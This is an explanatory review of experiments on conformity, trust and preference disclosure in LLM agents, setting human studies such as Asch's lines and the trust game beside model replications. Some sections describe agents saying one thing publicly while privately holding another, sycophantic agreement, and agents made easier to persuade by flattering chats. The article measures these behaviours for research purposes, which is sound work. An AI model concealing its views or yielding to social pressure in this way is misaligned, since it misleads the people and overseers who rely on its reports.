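# Trust, conformity and preference disclosure in LLM agents: the experiments and what they show

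## What is measured, and the human experiments behind it

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that is given a role, a context and choices to make, often alongside other agents. Developers have agents debate answers, check one another's work and vote, while social scientists use groups of them as stand-ins for people. Both uses raise questions that psychologists and economists have long asked about humans: whom an agent trusts, when it gives up its own answer for the group's, and whether it says openly what it prefers. Researchers have mostly studied these questions by rerunning the old human experiments with models in place of the volunteers.

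A typical trial has two steps. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, give a model a multiple-choice question, for instance how to classify a student's proposal that a plant gains mass in proportion to its daily hours of light. A model that correctly answers "a hypothesis" then gets the question again in a fresh prompt. This time the prompt also lists the answers of seven earlier participants, and all seven chose "a theory". The model has to reply with one letter and no explanation. (In a variant it writes out its working first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning.)

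The seven participants are lines of text that the experimenters wrote. These scripted peers give no reasons and cannot reply, which makes it easy to change one thing at a time. Other experimenters let several live agents talk to each other. Many also give each agent a persona, a description in the prompt of a person for the model to act as. Some add a private probe, a separate question whose answer no other agent sees.

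Conformity is a move from one's own answer or preference to that of the group. Soffer and colleagues turn it into a rate as follows:

conformity rate = trials answered with the majority's wrong answer ÷ all scored trials

A trial counts only if the model solved the question alone and gave a readable answer under pressure. If the model switches to a third option, the trial is included in the denominator but not the numerator. Other researchers count differently. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, run the same voting prompt 120 times and measure the share of votes for the option the peers favoured. Yashwanth YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, scores public statements by keyword and counts a neutral remark from an agent that privately disagrees as conformity. Because the definitions differ, a 60% rate under one can't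 be compared directly with a 60% rate under another.

### Asch's lines

The trial is a text version of an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956). Asch seated male college students in a classroom in groups of seven to nine and had them say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length. All but one student in each group were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The remaining student sat next to last, so he heard all but one of the others answer before he did.

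Students who judged the lines alone erred less than 1% of the time. The 123 who faced a majority erred on 36.8% of the critical comparisons. Soffer and colleagues quote about 32% from Asch's first report of 1951, close to the 31.8% that Asch (1955) gave for a majority of three. A single opponent had hardly any effect, two raised the error rate to 13.6%, and enlarging the majority beyond three added little.

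Breaking the majority's unanimity had a far larger effect. Subjects with one truthful partner erred a quarter as often; Soffer and colleagues give the error rate as 5.5%, citing the 1951 report. Errors also fell, to 9%, when Asch planted a dissenter who chose a line even further from the correct one than the majority's. But when a truthful partner joined the majority after six trials, subjects' errors rose again to about the level of those who had never had a partner.

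These averages conceal large differences between people. In the 1956 data, 29 of the 123 students never yielded and six yielded all twelve times, so about 95% defied the majority at least once. Textbooks rarely emphasize this independence. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described a survey of 20 textbooks in which 14 gave the share of answers that followed the majority and one gave the larger share that did not. Soffer and colleagues run each model with the randomness switched off, on 100 trials per condition, so a rate of 20% means that one respondent gave way on a fifth of the questions. The same rate among students could mean that a fifth of them always give way and the rest never do.

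The human benchmark has moved a little since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average error rate of 25%. In their own replication, with 210 subjects in Bern, the rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. They also found 38% conformity on political opinions, which, unlike line lengths, have no correct answer. Adetula, Adetula and colleagues add in *Conformity* that rates vary across cultures and that the effect has shrunk over the decades. The human rate in Franzen and Mader's figures ranges from 25% to 38%, so how a model compares with humans depends on which figure is used.

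### Two reasons to go along

Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards. Some who yielded had concluded "I am wrong, they are right." Others wanted to avoid spoiling the results, or saw their disagreement as a personal defect they had to hide. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, named these motives informational and normative influence, terms that LLM researchers still use. Informational influence means following others because one takes their answers as evidence about the world. Normative influence means following them to meet their expectations, and so gain acceptance or avoid conflict.

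To separate the two, they reran Asch's task with 101 students. In the face-to-face version, students heard three accomplices answer aloud. In the anonymous version, they sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed three other students' answers but were controlled by an accomplice. These simulated answers resemble those of a scripted peer in an LLM prompt. Students averaged 7.08 errors out of a possible 24 face to face and 5.92 when anonymous. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, errors among anonymous students rose to 12.47, even though following the others made the group less accurate. About half of these students mentioned feeling obligated to the group.

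The drop from 7.08 to 5.92 seems small given that the audience was removed. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that many students had not understood that they were anonymous. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) cites an Asch experiment in which conformity fell much further, from 43% in public to 12.5% in private. The private rate was still well above the 1% for people judging alone, so some of the influence was informational. Sowden and colleagues also consider the comparison flawed, because a subject who writes while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider and resist the group for that reason. In their own experiment, each subject sometimes typed and sometimes spoke their answers, and the confederates did the same.

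Deutsch and Gerard also found that students who first wrote down their own judgement, on an unsigned sheet that was never collected, made only 1.67 errors face to face instead of 7.08. LLM researchers have given this result too little attention. In the trial by Soffer and colleagues, the second prompt does not include the model's first answer, so the model has no earlier answer to stand by. The "change of answer" is the experimenters' comparison of two separate runs. A prompt that included the first answer would be a different experiment, and people's behaviour suggests that the results could differ greatly.

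### Minorities and hidden majorities

Asch's subjects faced a majority, whereas the psychologist Serge Moscovici asked how a small but consistent minority can influence people. He argued that people compare themselves with a majority and may go along just to end the conflict, while a minority that sticks to its position makes others examine whether it could be right. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in human studies majorities mainly produce compliance, which is agreement in public only, while minorities shift private judgement more than public behaviour. Minority influence is therefore closer to private acceptance, a change in what people answer when nobody is listening.

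Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it, each believing that the others accept it. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller showed that college students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with campus drinking. According to YS, this misperception kept the drinking culture going despite widespread private unease. Timur Kuran extended the idea to politics in 1995 with the term preference falsification, which means publicly stating a preference one does not hold because of social pressure. His account explains how a regime can look secure and then collapse quickly, because each person who speaks up shows others that they are not alone and makes it easier for the next person to speak.

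Asch's students could hear the others' answers, even though those answers were staged. In the cases described by Prentice and Miller and by Kuran, people act on a wrong guess about what others think. An experiment on pluralistic ignorance among agents therefore has to measure what each agent believes about the group as well as what it says to the group.

### Reliance, yielding and concealment

A respondent who follows seven peers may be reasoning well. Suppose the respondent thinks the answer is "hypothesis" and all seven peers say "theory". The respondent is right 99% of the time and each peer half the time, with four options and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones. The respondent's own answer then favours "hypothesis" by 0.99 to 0.0033, or 297 to 1, and each peer's answer favours "theory" by 0.5 to 0.167, or 3 to 1. If the peers answered independently, their combined odds are 3⁷,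 or 2,187 to 1, so the total evidence favours "theory" by about 7 to 1. If six of them merely repeated the first, their answers add no evidence, and the respondent should keep "hypothesis", which is then favoured by 99 to 1. Many of Asch's yielding subjects suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway.

Conformity is related to trust, the willingness to depend on another party at some risk. The party that trusts is the trustor, and the party it trusts is the trustee. Economists measure trust with a game in which one player gives another money that the other may or may not repay. In the line experiment, the stake is a correct answer. In practice, what matters is trust calibration, which is how closely an agent's reliance on a partner matches what the evidence and the stakes justify. Trials in which the majority is always wrong cannot measure calibration,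 because an agent that ignored everyone would get a perfect score. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that a model that resists every peer has become more independent without gaining judgement.

LLM researchers also distinguish conformity from sycophancy, which is agreement with the user. Soffer and colleagues argue that the two have different causes, because training on human ratings rewards a model for pleasing the person it answers but not for pleasing a third party such as a peer agent. Their prompts make the two somewhat hard to separate, because the peers' answers appear inside the user's message and a model could treat them as a hint from the user.

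Measuring preference disclosure, meaning whether an agent states, hides or misstates what it wants or thinks, also requires questioning the agent in private. An agent that says "theory" to the group but "hypothesis" in a private probe has complied, while one that says "theory" both times has accepted the group's answer. The transcript of the discussion looks the same in both cases. An agent can also adopt a false answer in private and never voice it, so Huang and colleagues asked each agent a private question after every round and compared the reply with its public message.

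YS probes agents before the discussion and tells them that nobody else can see the response. A probe at that point can confirm an agent's starting view but cannot detect a change of view during the meeting. Whenever it is given, a private answer is also only text written in reply to a different prompt. It is better evidence of what the agent would say unobserved than of any belief it may have.

### The model, the character and the person

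One of YS's example policies requires all employees to return to the office five days a week. The prompt gives an agent a name, a background and reasons to oppose the policy in private, and instructs it to "fit in and not be the difficult one". If the agent then praises the policy in the staff meeting, that shows how the model plays a character with those instructions, not how it behaves when nobody has described a character to it, which is closer to what Soffer and colleagues test. Learning whether real office workers behave the same way would require putting them in the same meeting and comparing the results. The match between simulated and human behaviour in the same situation is called behavioural fidelity. A plausible transcript does not establish it, because a model trained on many stories of people keeping quiet at work could write the scene convincingly and still get the frequency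 of silence wrong.

How to interpret a conformity result depends on where the agent's preference came from. Bito and colleagues ask agents to vote on whether a room should display an apple or a banana, and the prompt contains the sentence "Your current private preference is: Apple." Two peers say banana. If the agent votes banana, it has departed from a line in its instructions, but nobody has shown that it wanted the apple. Assigning the preference lets the experimenters know exactly which view the agent is supposed to hold and study questions without a right answer. They can also cancel any leaning the model has of its own by swapping the fruits and averaging the results. But an agent told both to hold a view and to fit in has conflicting instructions, and its choice may reveal more about how the model ranks instructions than about how it responds to social pressure.

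If a model has not been told what to prefer, experimenters have to infer its preference from its own answers. They ask beforehand, without peers, and preferably many times, since a single answer may be chance. Huang and colleagues do something similar for facts. They give their ordinary agents no answer to defend, and before the first round they ask each one for its own answer. If such an agent later gives a different answer, in public or in private, it has at least moved away from the one it first gave on its own.

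## Trust games and trust questionnaires given to LLM agents

In the standard trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, two strangers play for money. The trustor gets $10 and sends N dollars of it to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, so the trustee receives 3N dollars and may return any part of it. If the trustor sends $5 and the trustee returns $7 of the resulting $15, the trustor ends with $12 and the trustee with $8. Both are better off than if the trustor had sent nothing. If the trustee instead keeps all $15, the trustor ends with $5.

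A trustor who starts with $10 and sends N dollars, which are tripled, finishes with 10 − N + 3rN dollars if the trustee returns a share r. Each dollar sent brings back 3r dollars, so sending money is profitable only if r is above one third. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of human games in which the average share returned was 0.372. At that rate, a trustor who sends all $10 gets back $11.16, a profit of $1.16 that would become a loss if the trustee returned a slightly smaller share.

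People may also send money because they are generous, or because they like seeing $1 become $3 for someone else. The dictator game measures how much they send for these reasons. Its rules are the same, except that the trustee can't return anything and the trustor knows it, so sending $5 always leaves $5 for the trustor and $15 for the trustee. Since this is the only difference between the games, economists attribute the gap between the average amounts sent to expected reciprocity. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses human data as a benchmark. In that data, people sent an average of $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game, so about $2.4 of the $6.0 depended on the hope of getting something back.

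### GPT-4 against the human averages

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and had each model they tested play these personas. They tested GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, and the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, all of which are now several generations old. Their best-known conclusion is that GPT-4 agents show high "behavioural alignment" with people, which would mean researchers could use them in place of human subjects to study trust.

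GPT-4 sent $6.9 in the trust game and $6.3 in the dictator game. People also sent more in the trust game, and the difference for GPT-4 just reaches significance (p = 0.05 in a one-tailed test, against 0.01 for people). However, the possibility of a return added only $0.6 to what GPT-4 sent, a quarter of the human effect. This increase makes up 9% of GPT-4's transfer in the trust game, compared with 40% for people.

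Most of the mismatch comes from the dictator game, where GPT-4 gave away $2.7 more than people did. An agent that gives away nearly two thirds of its money when it can get nothing back is mainly being generous, so the $6.9 it sent in the trust game is poor evidence of trust. GPT-3.5 seems to have had the same tendency. In a 2023 experiment covered by *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between models and people, GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than people in the dictator role did. The dollars in these prompts are imaginary, so the models lose nothing by giving them away.

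In another pair of games, GPT-4 preferred relying on a person to gambling, as people did, but its preference was twice as large. The trustor chooses between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a better outcome, which is decided by a lottery in one game and by whether a person reciprocates in the other. People took the chance 54% of the time when it meant trusting a person and 29% of the time when it was a gamble, a difference of 25 percentage points. GPT-4 did so 72% and 21% of the time, a difference of 51 points. Xie and colleagues define behaviour as aligned if it is influenced by the same factors as human behaviour and develops similarly over time. A result in the right direction but of the wrong size can meet that definition, but predicting how much more people would trust under a new policy requires the right size.

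GPT-4 did better in a game that tests how trustors respond to risk. The trustor can choose a certain $10 for each player or trust the partner. If the partner honours the trust, both get $15. If not, the trustor gets $8 and the partner $22. The prompt gives the probability p that the partner will honour the trust. A trustor who cares only about their own average payoff should trust when 15p + 8(1 − p) is more than 10, or when p is above 2/7 (about 29%). A companion game has the same payoffs, but chance decides the outcome instead of the partner. The share of GPT-4 personas that took the risk rose with p along a curve close to the human one, whereas Vicuna-13b hardly responded to p.

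The sixth game repeats the trust game with the same two players. Xie and colleagues identified three patterns in 16 human groups: trustees usually return more than the trustor sent, the share they return stays roughly constant until the last round, and the amounts don't fluctuate much. The patterns appeared, in that order, in 87.5%, 87.5% and 100% of the GPT-4 groups, and in 62.5%, 56.25% and 43.75% of the GPT-3.5 groups. They are easy to match, since a pair of agents that sent $5 and returned $7 in every round would satisfy all three without reacting to each other.

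Stable behaviour over several rounds can mean that a model is not learning from what the other players do. Some support for this comes from another repeated game, the public goods game, in which players pay into a shared pot and everyone profits from the others' payments. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play ten rounds. People start by contributing about half their money and gradually contribute less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size, and the models did not defect in the last round even when the prompt told them it was the last.

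Because a positive amount could be a random number, Xie and colleagues also required that the agent's stated reasoning explain it. Each agent wrote out its beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing. One persona expressed "a strong belief in the goodness of humanity" and sent $10, while a more cautious one said it knew nothing about the other player and sent $5. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects to this check, citing research in which such text did not reliably explain a model's decisions. The check is also easy to pass, because a language model that has just written warmly about humanity will tend to choose a large number. The difference between GPT-4's responses to high and low p is better evidence that its choices were not random.

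The researchers also varied the prompt of the basic trust game. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more than in the basic game when the prompt identified the trustee as a woman, and $0.21 less when it identified the trustee as a man. The instruction "you must not trust the other player" lowered the amount most models sent (by $1.26 for text-davinci-003), but only a few models, including GPT-4, followed both this instruction and its opposite. Chain-of-thought reasoning changed GPT-4's average by $0.02. Most models sent more to a partner described as human than to one described as an LLM agent. Experimenters have also tested this preference with conformity tasks.

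### Reruns on newer models

Later experiments repeated parts of this work on models from 2025 and 2026, and the amounts the models send vary so much that "LLM agents trust" is no longer a useful summary. In the repeated investment game of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), GPT-4o mini invested 39% of its money and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite invested 1%. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) adapted the trust game of Xie and colleagues for two open models with 32 billion parameters. Before any further training, one of them, OLMo 3.1, sent a stranger $2.3, compared with $6.0 for people and $6.9 for GPT-4. These experiments used different prompts, which may explain part of the variation.

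Yan and colleagues directly measured how much money 20 models expect a trustee to return after a transfer. They showed a model five past transactions and asked what share of the money the next trustee would return. They used the answer to randomly generate five new transactions, showed those to the model in a fresh prompt, and asked again, repeating this 30 times. Five transactions carry little information, so the starting data soon stop affecting the answers, which drift towards whatever the model assumes by default. They ran 270 of these chains per model, with starting shares between 0.1 and 0.9.

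GPT-4.1's answers came closest to the human distribution. Some newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, expected trustees to return less than the human average of 0.372, and the answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two peaks. So newer models are not steadily becoming more human-like on this measure. The human benchmark also doesn't quite match the question, because it records what trustees actually returned, and people's expectations may be higher or lower. A model could also match the returns because its training data included the research.

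Having the published research in their training data has not been enough for LLM agents to reproduce its results. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 classic human studies, including the 1995 trust game, on ten models such as Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They kept the original sample sizes and statistical tests, then estimated the probability that the agents' data and the human data support the same conclusion. The average was 0.343 for the four studies of strategic games, the lowest of the three groups of studies, compared with 0.464 for social psychology. Effect sizes also matched poorly. The best agent scored 0.265 on a measure where an ideal repetition with people would score about 0.93. These figures pool several studies, so they don't show the result for the trust game alone, but they confirm that matching the size of human effects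 is harder than GPT-4's early results suggested.

Liu and colleagues found that the description of the participant could matter more than the choice of model. Giving agents the age, gender and occupation of the original subjects improved the match with those subjects for nine of ten models, and adding a life story did not improve it further on average. The 53 personas that Xie and colleagues used therefore probably affected their results. GPT-4 might not have sent the same $6.9 without them, or with 53 others.

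As in Asch's experiment, averages can hide large differences between people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human records from personality surveys and economic games, including the trust game. Across nine tasks, six leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human averages, missing them by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but had the narrowest spread of the six. A market or village simulated with these models would leave out many of the unusually trusting and unusually suspicious people.

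### Whom the models would trust

Players in the basic trust game know nothing about each other, whereas a bank or a parent knows something about the person they are asked to trust. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) used a psychological theory in which trust depends on the trustee's competence, benevolence (meaning well towards the trustor) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). They wrote five scenarios in which somebody asks about a senior manager, a friend who needs a business loan, a friend founding a charity, a trip instructor or a babysitter.

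Each prompt describes the person as high or low in each of competence, benevolence and integrity, and gives a gender, one of three ages and one of three religions, which makes 144 combinations. The model first comments on the person. It then gives a number, such as the size of the loan, the hours it would leave a child with the babysitter or, for the manager, a score on a trust questionnaire. Finally, it rates the person on the same three qualities. Each combination was run 12 times in each of five scenarios on each of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 43,200 runs. A thousand people answered the same questions, 200 per scenario.

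The table gives the correlation between each rating and the amount of trust, for GPT-5 and for people.

| Scenario | GPT-5: competence | GPT-5: benevolence | GPT-5: integrity | People: competence | People: benevolence | People: integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Loan | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Donation | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
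| Trip instructor | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Babysitter | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Both GPT-5 and people mostly gave competence and integrity more weight than benevolence. Lerman and Dover describe the models as more extreme and consistent than people, and the table supports this for loans, donations and babysitters. But for the manager and the trip instructor, people's answers followed the three qualities about as closely as GPT-5's did.

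Some of the remaining difference may be an artefact. The 12 repetitions come from one model, while every human answer comes from a different person with their own idea of a normal donation. These differences add noise, which lowers the human correlations. Lerman and Dover acknowledge this mismatch and also point out that asking for the decision and the ratings in the same conversation could inflate the correlations, since a model that has just recommended a large loan might rate the borrower to match.

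People and models also differed in how strongly their ratings of the three qualities were correlated. In the manager scenario, people's ratings of benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.34 for GPT-5. For competence and integrity, the correlations were 0.54 for people and 0.13 for GPT-5. Lerman and Dover interpret the human pattern as a halo effect, in which someone who seems good in one way seems good in other ways too. Because the experimenters varied the qualities independently, a careful reader of the descriptions should find little connection between them. GPT-5 came closer to this than people did, so its ratings were more accurate but simulated human judgment less faithfully.

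The demographic biases appeared mainly where money was involved. Depending on the model, a Jewish loan applicant got roughly $2,000 to $14,000 more than a Christian one with the same qualities, and most models recommended about $5,000 more for men than for women. Being 60 instead of 20 raised the suggested donation by up to $1,700. The models showed little bias when judging babysitters and trip instructors, except that one Gemini model trusted older instructors less. People's biases were weaker and less consistent, although 200 respondents per scenario are too few to rule out small biases.

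GPT-4 favoured women in the trust game, but most of these models favoured men in the loan scenario, so a gender bias measured in one task may not have the same direction in another. A developer who wants to use a model for lending would have to test it on loan decisions.

### Stated trust and trusting behaviour

Lerman and Dover's models judged strangers from a description. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether one agent could win another's trust by talking to it, and whether different measures of that trust would give consistent results. The experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, with the same model playing both trustor and trustee.

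The experimenters tried to build trust in three ways, across 24 conditions. In eight conditions, the two agents chatted for three turns each, with the trustee following a different style in each condition, such as humour or compliments. In six, the experimenters inserted a different prewritten friendly conversation. In the other ten, they described the relationship in the trustor's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), for example by telling the trustor that it deeply trusts its partner. They wrote five such prompts and used each with and without a chat.

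After each, they measured trust in three ways:

- **Questionnaire:** The trustor answered 18 questions from a psychological scale for close relationships, covering dependability, faith and predictability. The trustee asks them itself, as in "Have you found that I am thoroughly dependable?"
- **Investment games:** The trustor played 36 variants with budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. The score is the share of the budget that it invested.
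- **Persuasion:** The trustee argued against the trustor's default answer to 434 disputed yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons of politicians. The score is the share of answers that changed. The argument was the same in every condition, so only the relationship varied.

The experimenters compared every score with the model's answer to the same question in a new conversation without any trust-building. Persuasion rose clearly under all the approaches. On the questionnaire, GPT-4o and Gemini expressed much more trust in their partner after a chat, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. Investments rose mainly for Gemini. With larger budgets, DeepSeek invested less after trust-building than without it.

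For each measure, Buyl and colleagues then ranked the 24 conditions by how much they raised the score, averaged over the three models, and correlated the rankings. Measures of the same type were positively correlated, at 0.34 to 0.64 among the three parts of the questionnaire, 0.18 to 0.52 among the investment games, and 0.88 between the two persuasion tests. The questionnaire's correlations with the other measures were as follows.

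| Questionnaire part | Invest, $10 | Invest, $1,000 | Invest, $100,000 | Persuasion, yes/no | Persuasion, politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Faith | −0.12 | −0.54 | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Predictability | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 |

Buyl and colleagues call these correlations small to strongly negative. With 24 conditions, a correlation must be at least about 0.41 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and only two of the fifteen are, both for the $1,000 games. It therefore seems safer to conclude that stated trust did not predict the other measures than that it predicted them negatively. The correlations also compare conditions, so they show whether methods of building trust that raise one measure tend to raise another. They don't show that, within a given condition, trustors who expressed more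 trust invested less.

Two conditions show why the figure for faith is negative. A humorous chat raised the faith that the trustor stated to its partner by 12.0 percentage points but lowered investment in the $1,000 games by 10.0 points. A system prompt describing deep trust, without a chat, raised stated faith by only 3.7 points but raised investment by 12.2. The humorous chat also raised persuasion on the yes-or-no questions by 16 points, so an agent could invest less while becoming easier to persuade.

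An agent's stated trust may be a poor guide to its behaviour. The partner asks whether it is dependable just after a friendly conversation, so a polite answer is the natural reply. Buyl and colleagues suspect that social cues and sycophancy explain much of the stated trust. Three turns of small talk also give the agent no evidence of whether the partner repays money or gives correct answers. The tasks differ too, since someone may like a colleague and accept their view on a factual question but refuse to lend them $1,000. Social scientists disagree about how well questionnaires and games match in people as well, so a mismatch is not necessarily peculiar to LLMs.

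Asking LLMs for a forecast instead of a feeling reduces the effect of politeness on their answers, but Kumar and colleagues found that forecasts don't always match transfers either. They trained copies of OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3-32B on documents that described AI users as either mostly helping others ("prosocial") or mostly exploiting them ("antisocial"). In separate prompts, they asked each copy how much it would send and how much it would expect back if it sent all $10. With an unfamiliar person, the antisocial OLMo expected $13.2 back, slightly more than the prosocial copy's $12.6, but it sent only $1.1, compared with $3.4 for the prosocial copy. When Qwen saw ten past exchanges in which an AI user had been generous, both copies expected about $15 back, but the prosocial copy sent $8.6 and the antisocial copy sent $3.7.

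Qwen's questionnaire answers were no better at predicting how much money it sent. The antisocial copy scored lowest on a six-item scale of general trust in people, but it sent strangers more money than the original model did. Kumar and colleagues also replaced the partner with a random device that had a record of returning very little. The antisocial copy sent the device $7.19, compared with $0.08 to a person with the same record. Any money the device does not return goes to another participant, so these transfers may be gifts, as in the dictator game.

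Researchers who simulate people may also want to know whether a model's beliefs about a type of person match how it plays that type. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models how much money people of different ages, education levels and personalities would send in the trust game. They then had the same models play the game as 50 personas with those traits. For each trait, they compared the predicted order of the groups with the order in the simulated games. The median correlation was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B.

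All three models correctly predicted how the levels of openness, a personality trait, would rank when they played, but not how strongly openness would affect transfers. The share of the variation in transfers that openness explained differed between prediction and play by about 55 percentage points. Giving the models the rules of the game before asking for their beliefs about interpersonal trust did not bring those beliefs closer to how they played. Larger models may be more consistent than these fairly small ones from 2024, but a researcher can't establish that by asking a model how its characters will behave.

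Trust games with imaginary money also have a weakness, because the agent's task doesn't suffer when its partner keeps the money. Some experimenters therefore give the agent a job to finish and let it use some of its resources to check a teammate's work, so that both trust and suspicion have a downside.

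## Paying to check a teammate's work: how trust forms, breaks and recovers

In an escape-room game designed by Yujiao Chen (2026), four agents must submit a four-part password. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle. Each agent gets one puzzle and four coins. It can't see the other puzzles or their answers, only a public list of which agents endorse an answer to each puzzle.

In each round, an agent can pass, check or volunteer. A check costs one coin and shows the agent another puzzle, which it solves itself. If its answer matches the one on the list, its name is added to the endorsements, and if not, its answer is added as a rival under its name. A volunteer submits the whole password, choosing between any rival answers. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game kills one living agent at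 random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the dead score zero.

The model under test plays three of the agents, A, B and C. The fourth, D, is a scripted teammate that gives right or wrong answers on a schedule set by Chen. The team plays a series of games, and A, B and C carry a running summary of earlier games into each new one. Nobody announces D's errors, so the others can notice one only if somebody checks D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or if a volunteer dies.

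### Fewer checks for a reliable teammate

Some models check a lot whoever their partner is, so Chen compares each model with a memoryless version of itself. That version plays the same game with the same coins but carries nothing over from earlier games. Trust is the reduction in checking:

trust formed = 1 − (checks per game with memory ÷ checks per game without memory)

Without memory, Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.86 checks per game. With memory and a D that was always right, it made 1.33, or 73% fewer. These counts must cover A, B and C together, because one agent has only four coins and three puzzles to check. Together they could usefully make nine checks, so Opus went from making just over half of these to about a seventh.

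Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reduced their checking, and the four larger models' reductions ranged from roughly 60% to 85%. The two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed little or no reduction. Although Chen ran only five series of games with a reliable D for each model, the confidence intervals exclude zero for the four larger models but not for the two smaller ones.

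A model that forms no trust by this measure may still check very little. When D was reliable, GPT-5.4 mini's agents finished with an average of 3.44 of their four coins. The missing coins went to either checks or deaths, so the three agents together made at most about 1.7 checks per game, compared with 2.20 for Sonnet. GPT-5.4 mini apparently checked so little without memory that it had little room to check less with it. Chen's measure shows how much a model's checking changes with experience, so a developer who wants to know how much a model will check also needs the raw number of checks.

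A small model that keeps paying for checks at the same rate may still be able to recognise a reliable partner. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could pick the most reliable of four peers from a record of past interactions. Most models did so more than 90% of the time on one set of questions. On a much harder set, two small Qwen 3 models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

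The measure also counts checks on every teammate, not only D. With a reliable D, 12% of Opus's checks were on D's puzzle, or about 0.16 per game. If Opus without memory spread its 4.86 checks evenly over the puzzles, about 1.6 were on D's. Memory would then have reduced checks on D by about 1.5 and checks on the other agents, which are copies of Opus, by about 2. On that assumption, more than half of the "trust" was in teammates whose reliability Chen did not control.

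### After D makes mistakes

Chen also ran 11-game series in which D was wrong once, twice or three times. The table gives the results for the two Claude models, counting only the games in which D was right, so any extra checking reflects suspicion left over from other games. If checks were spread evenly, 33% would go to D's puzzle.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share on D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share on D |
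|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59% | 2.15 | 45% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

Chen divides the larger models into two types by how they responded to a failure. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D's puzzle, while Opus and Sonnet became more cautious towards the whole team. The shift towards D was statistically significant only for the first two models.

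The table suggests a less sharp division. A single error did make Opus check more without singling out D, but it barely changed Sonnet's averages. After two errors in a row at the start, both models directed more than half of their checks at D. Evidently they can also identify which teammate made the errors, but they seem to need more evidence.

Four of the five schedules with errors begin with an error in game 1, before the agents have any record of D. These mostly show how trust forms after a bad start. Existing trust can break only when D fails later, in game 4 or 5. Chen reports that for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, an error that broke an established good record left more lasting suspicion. People may not react this way. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 drivers used a simulated self-driving car that swerved into the next lane either early or late in a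 drive. Their trust ratings fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

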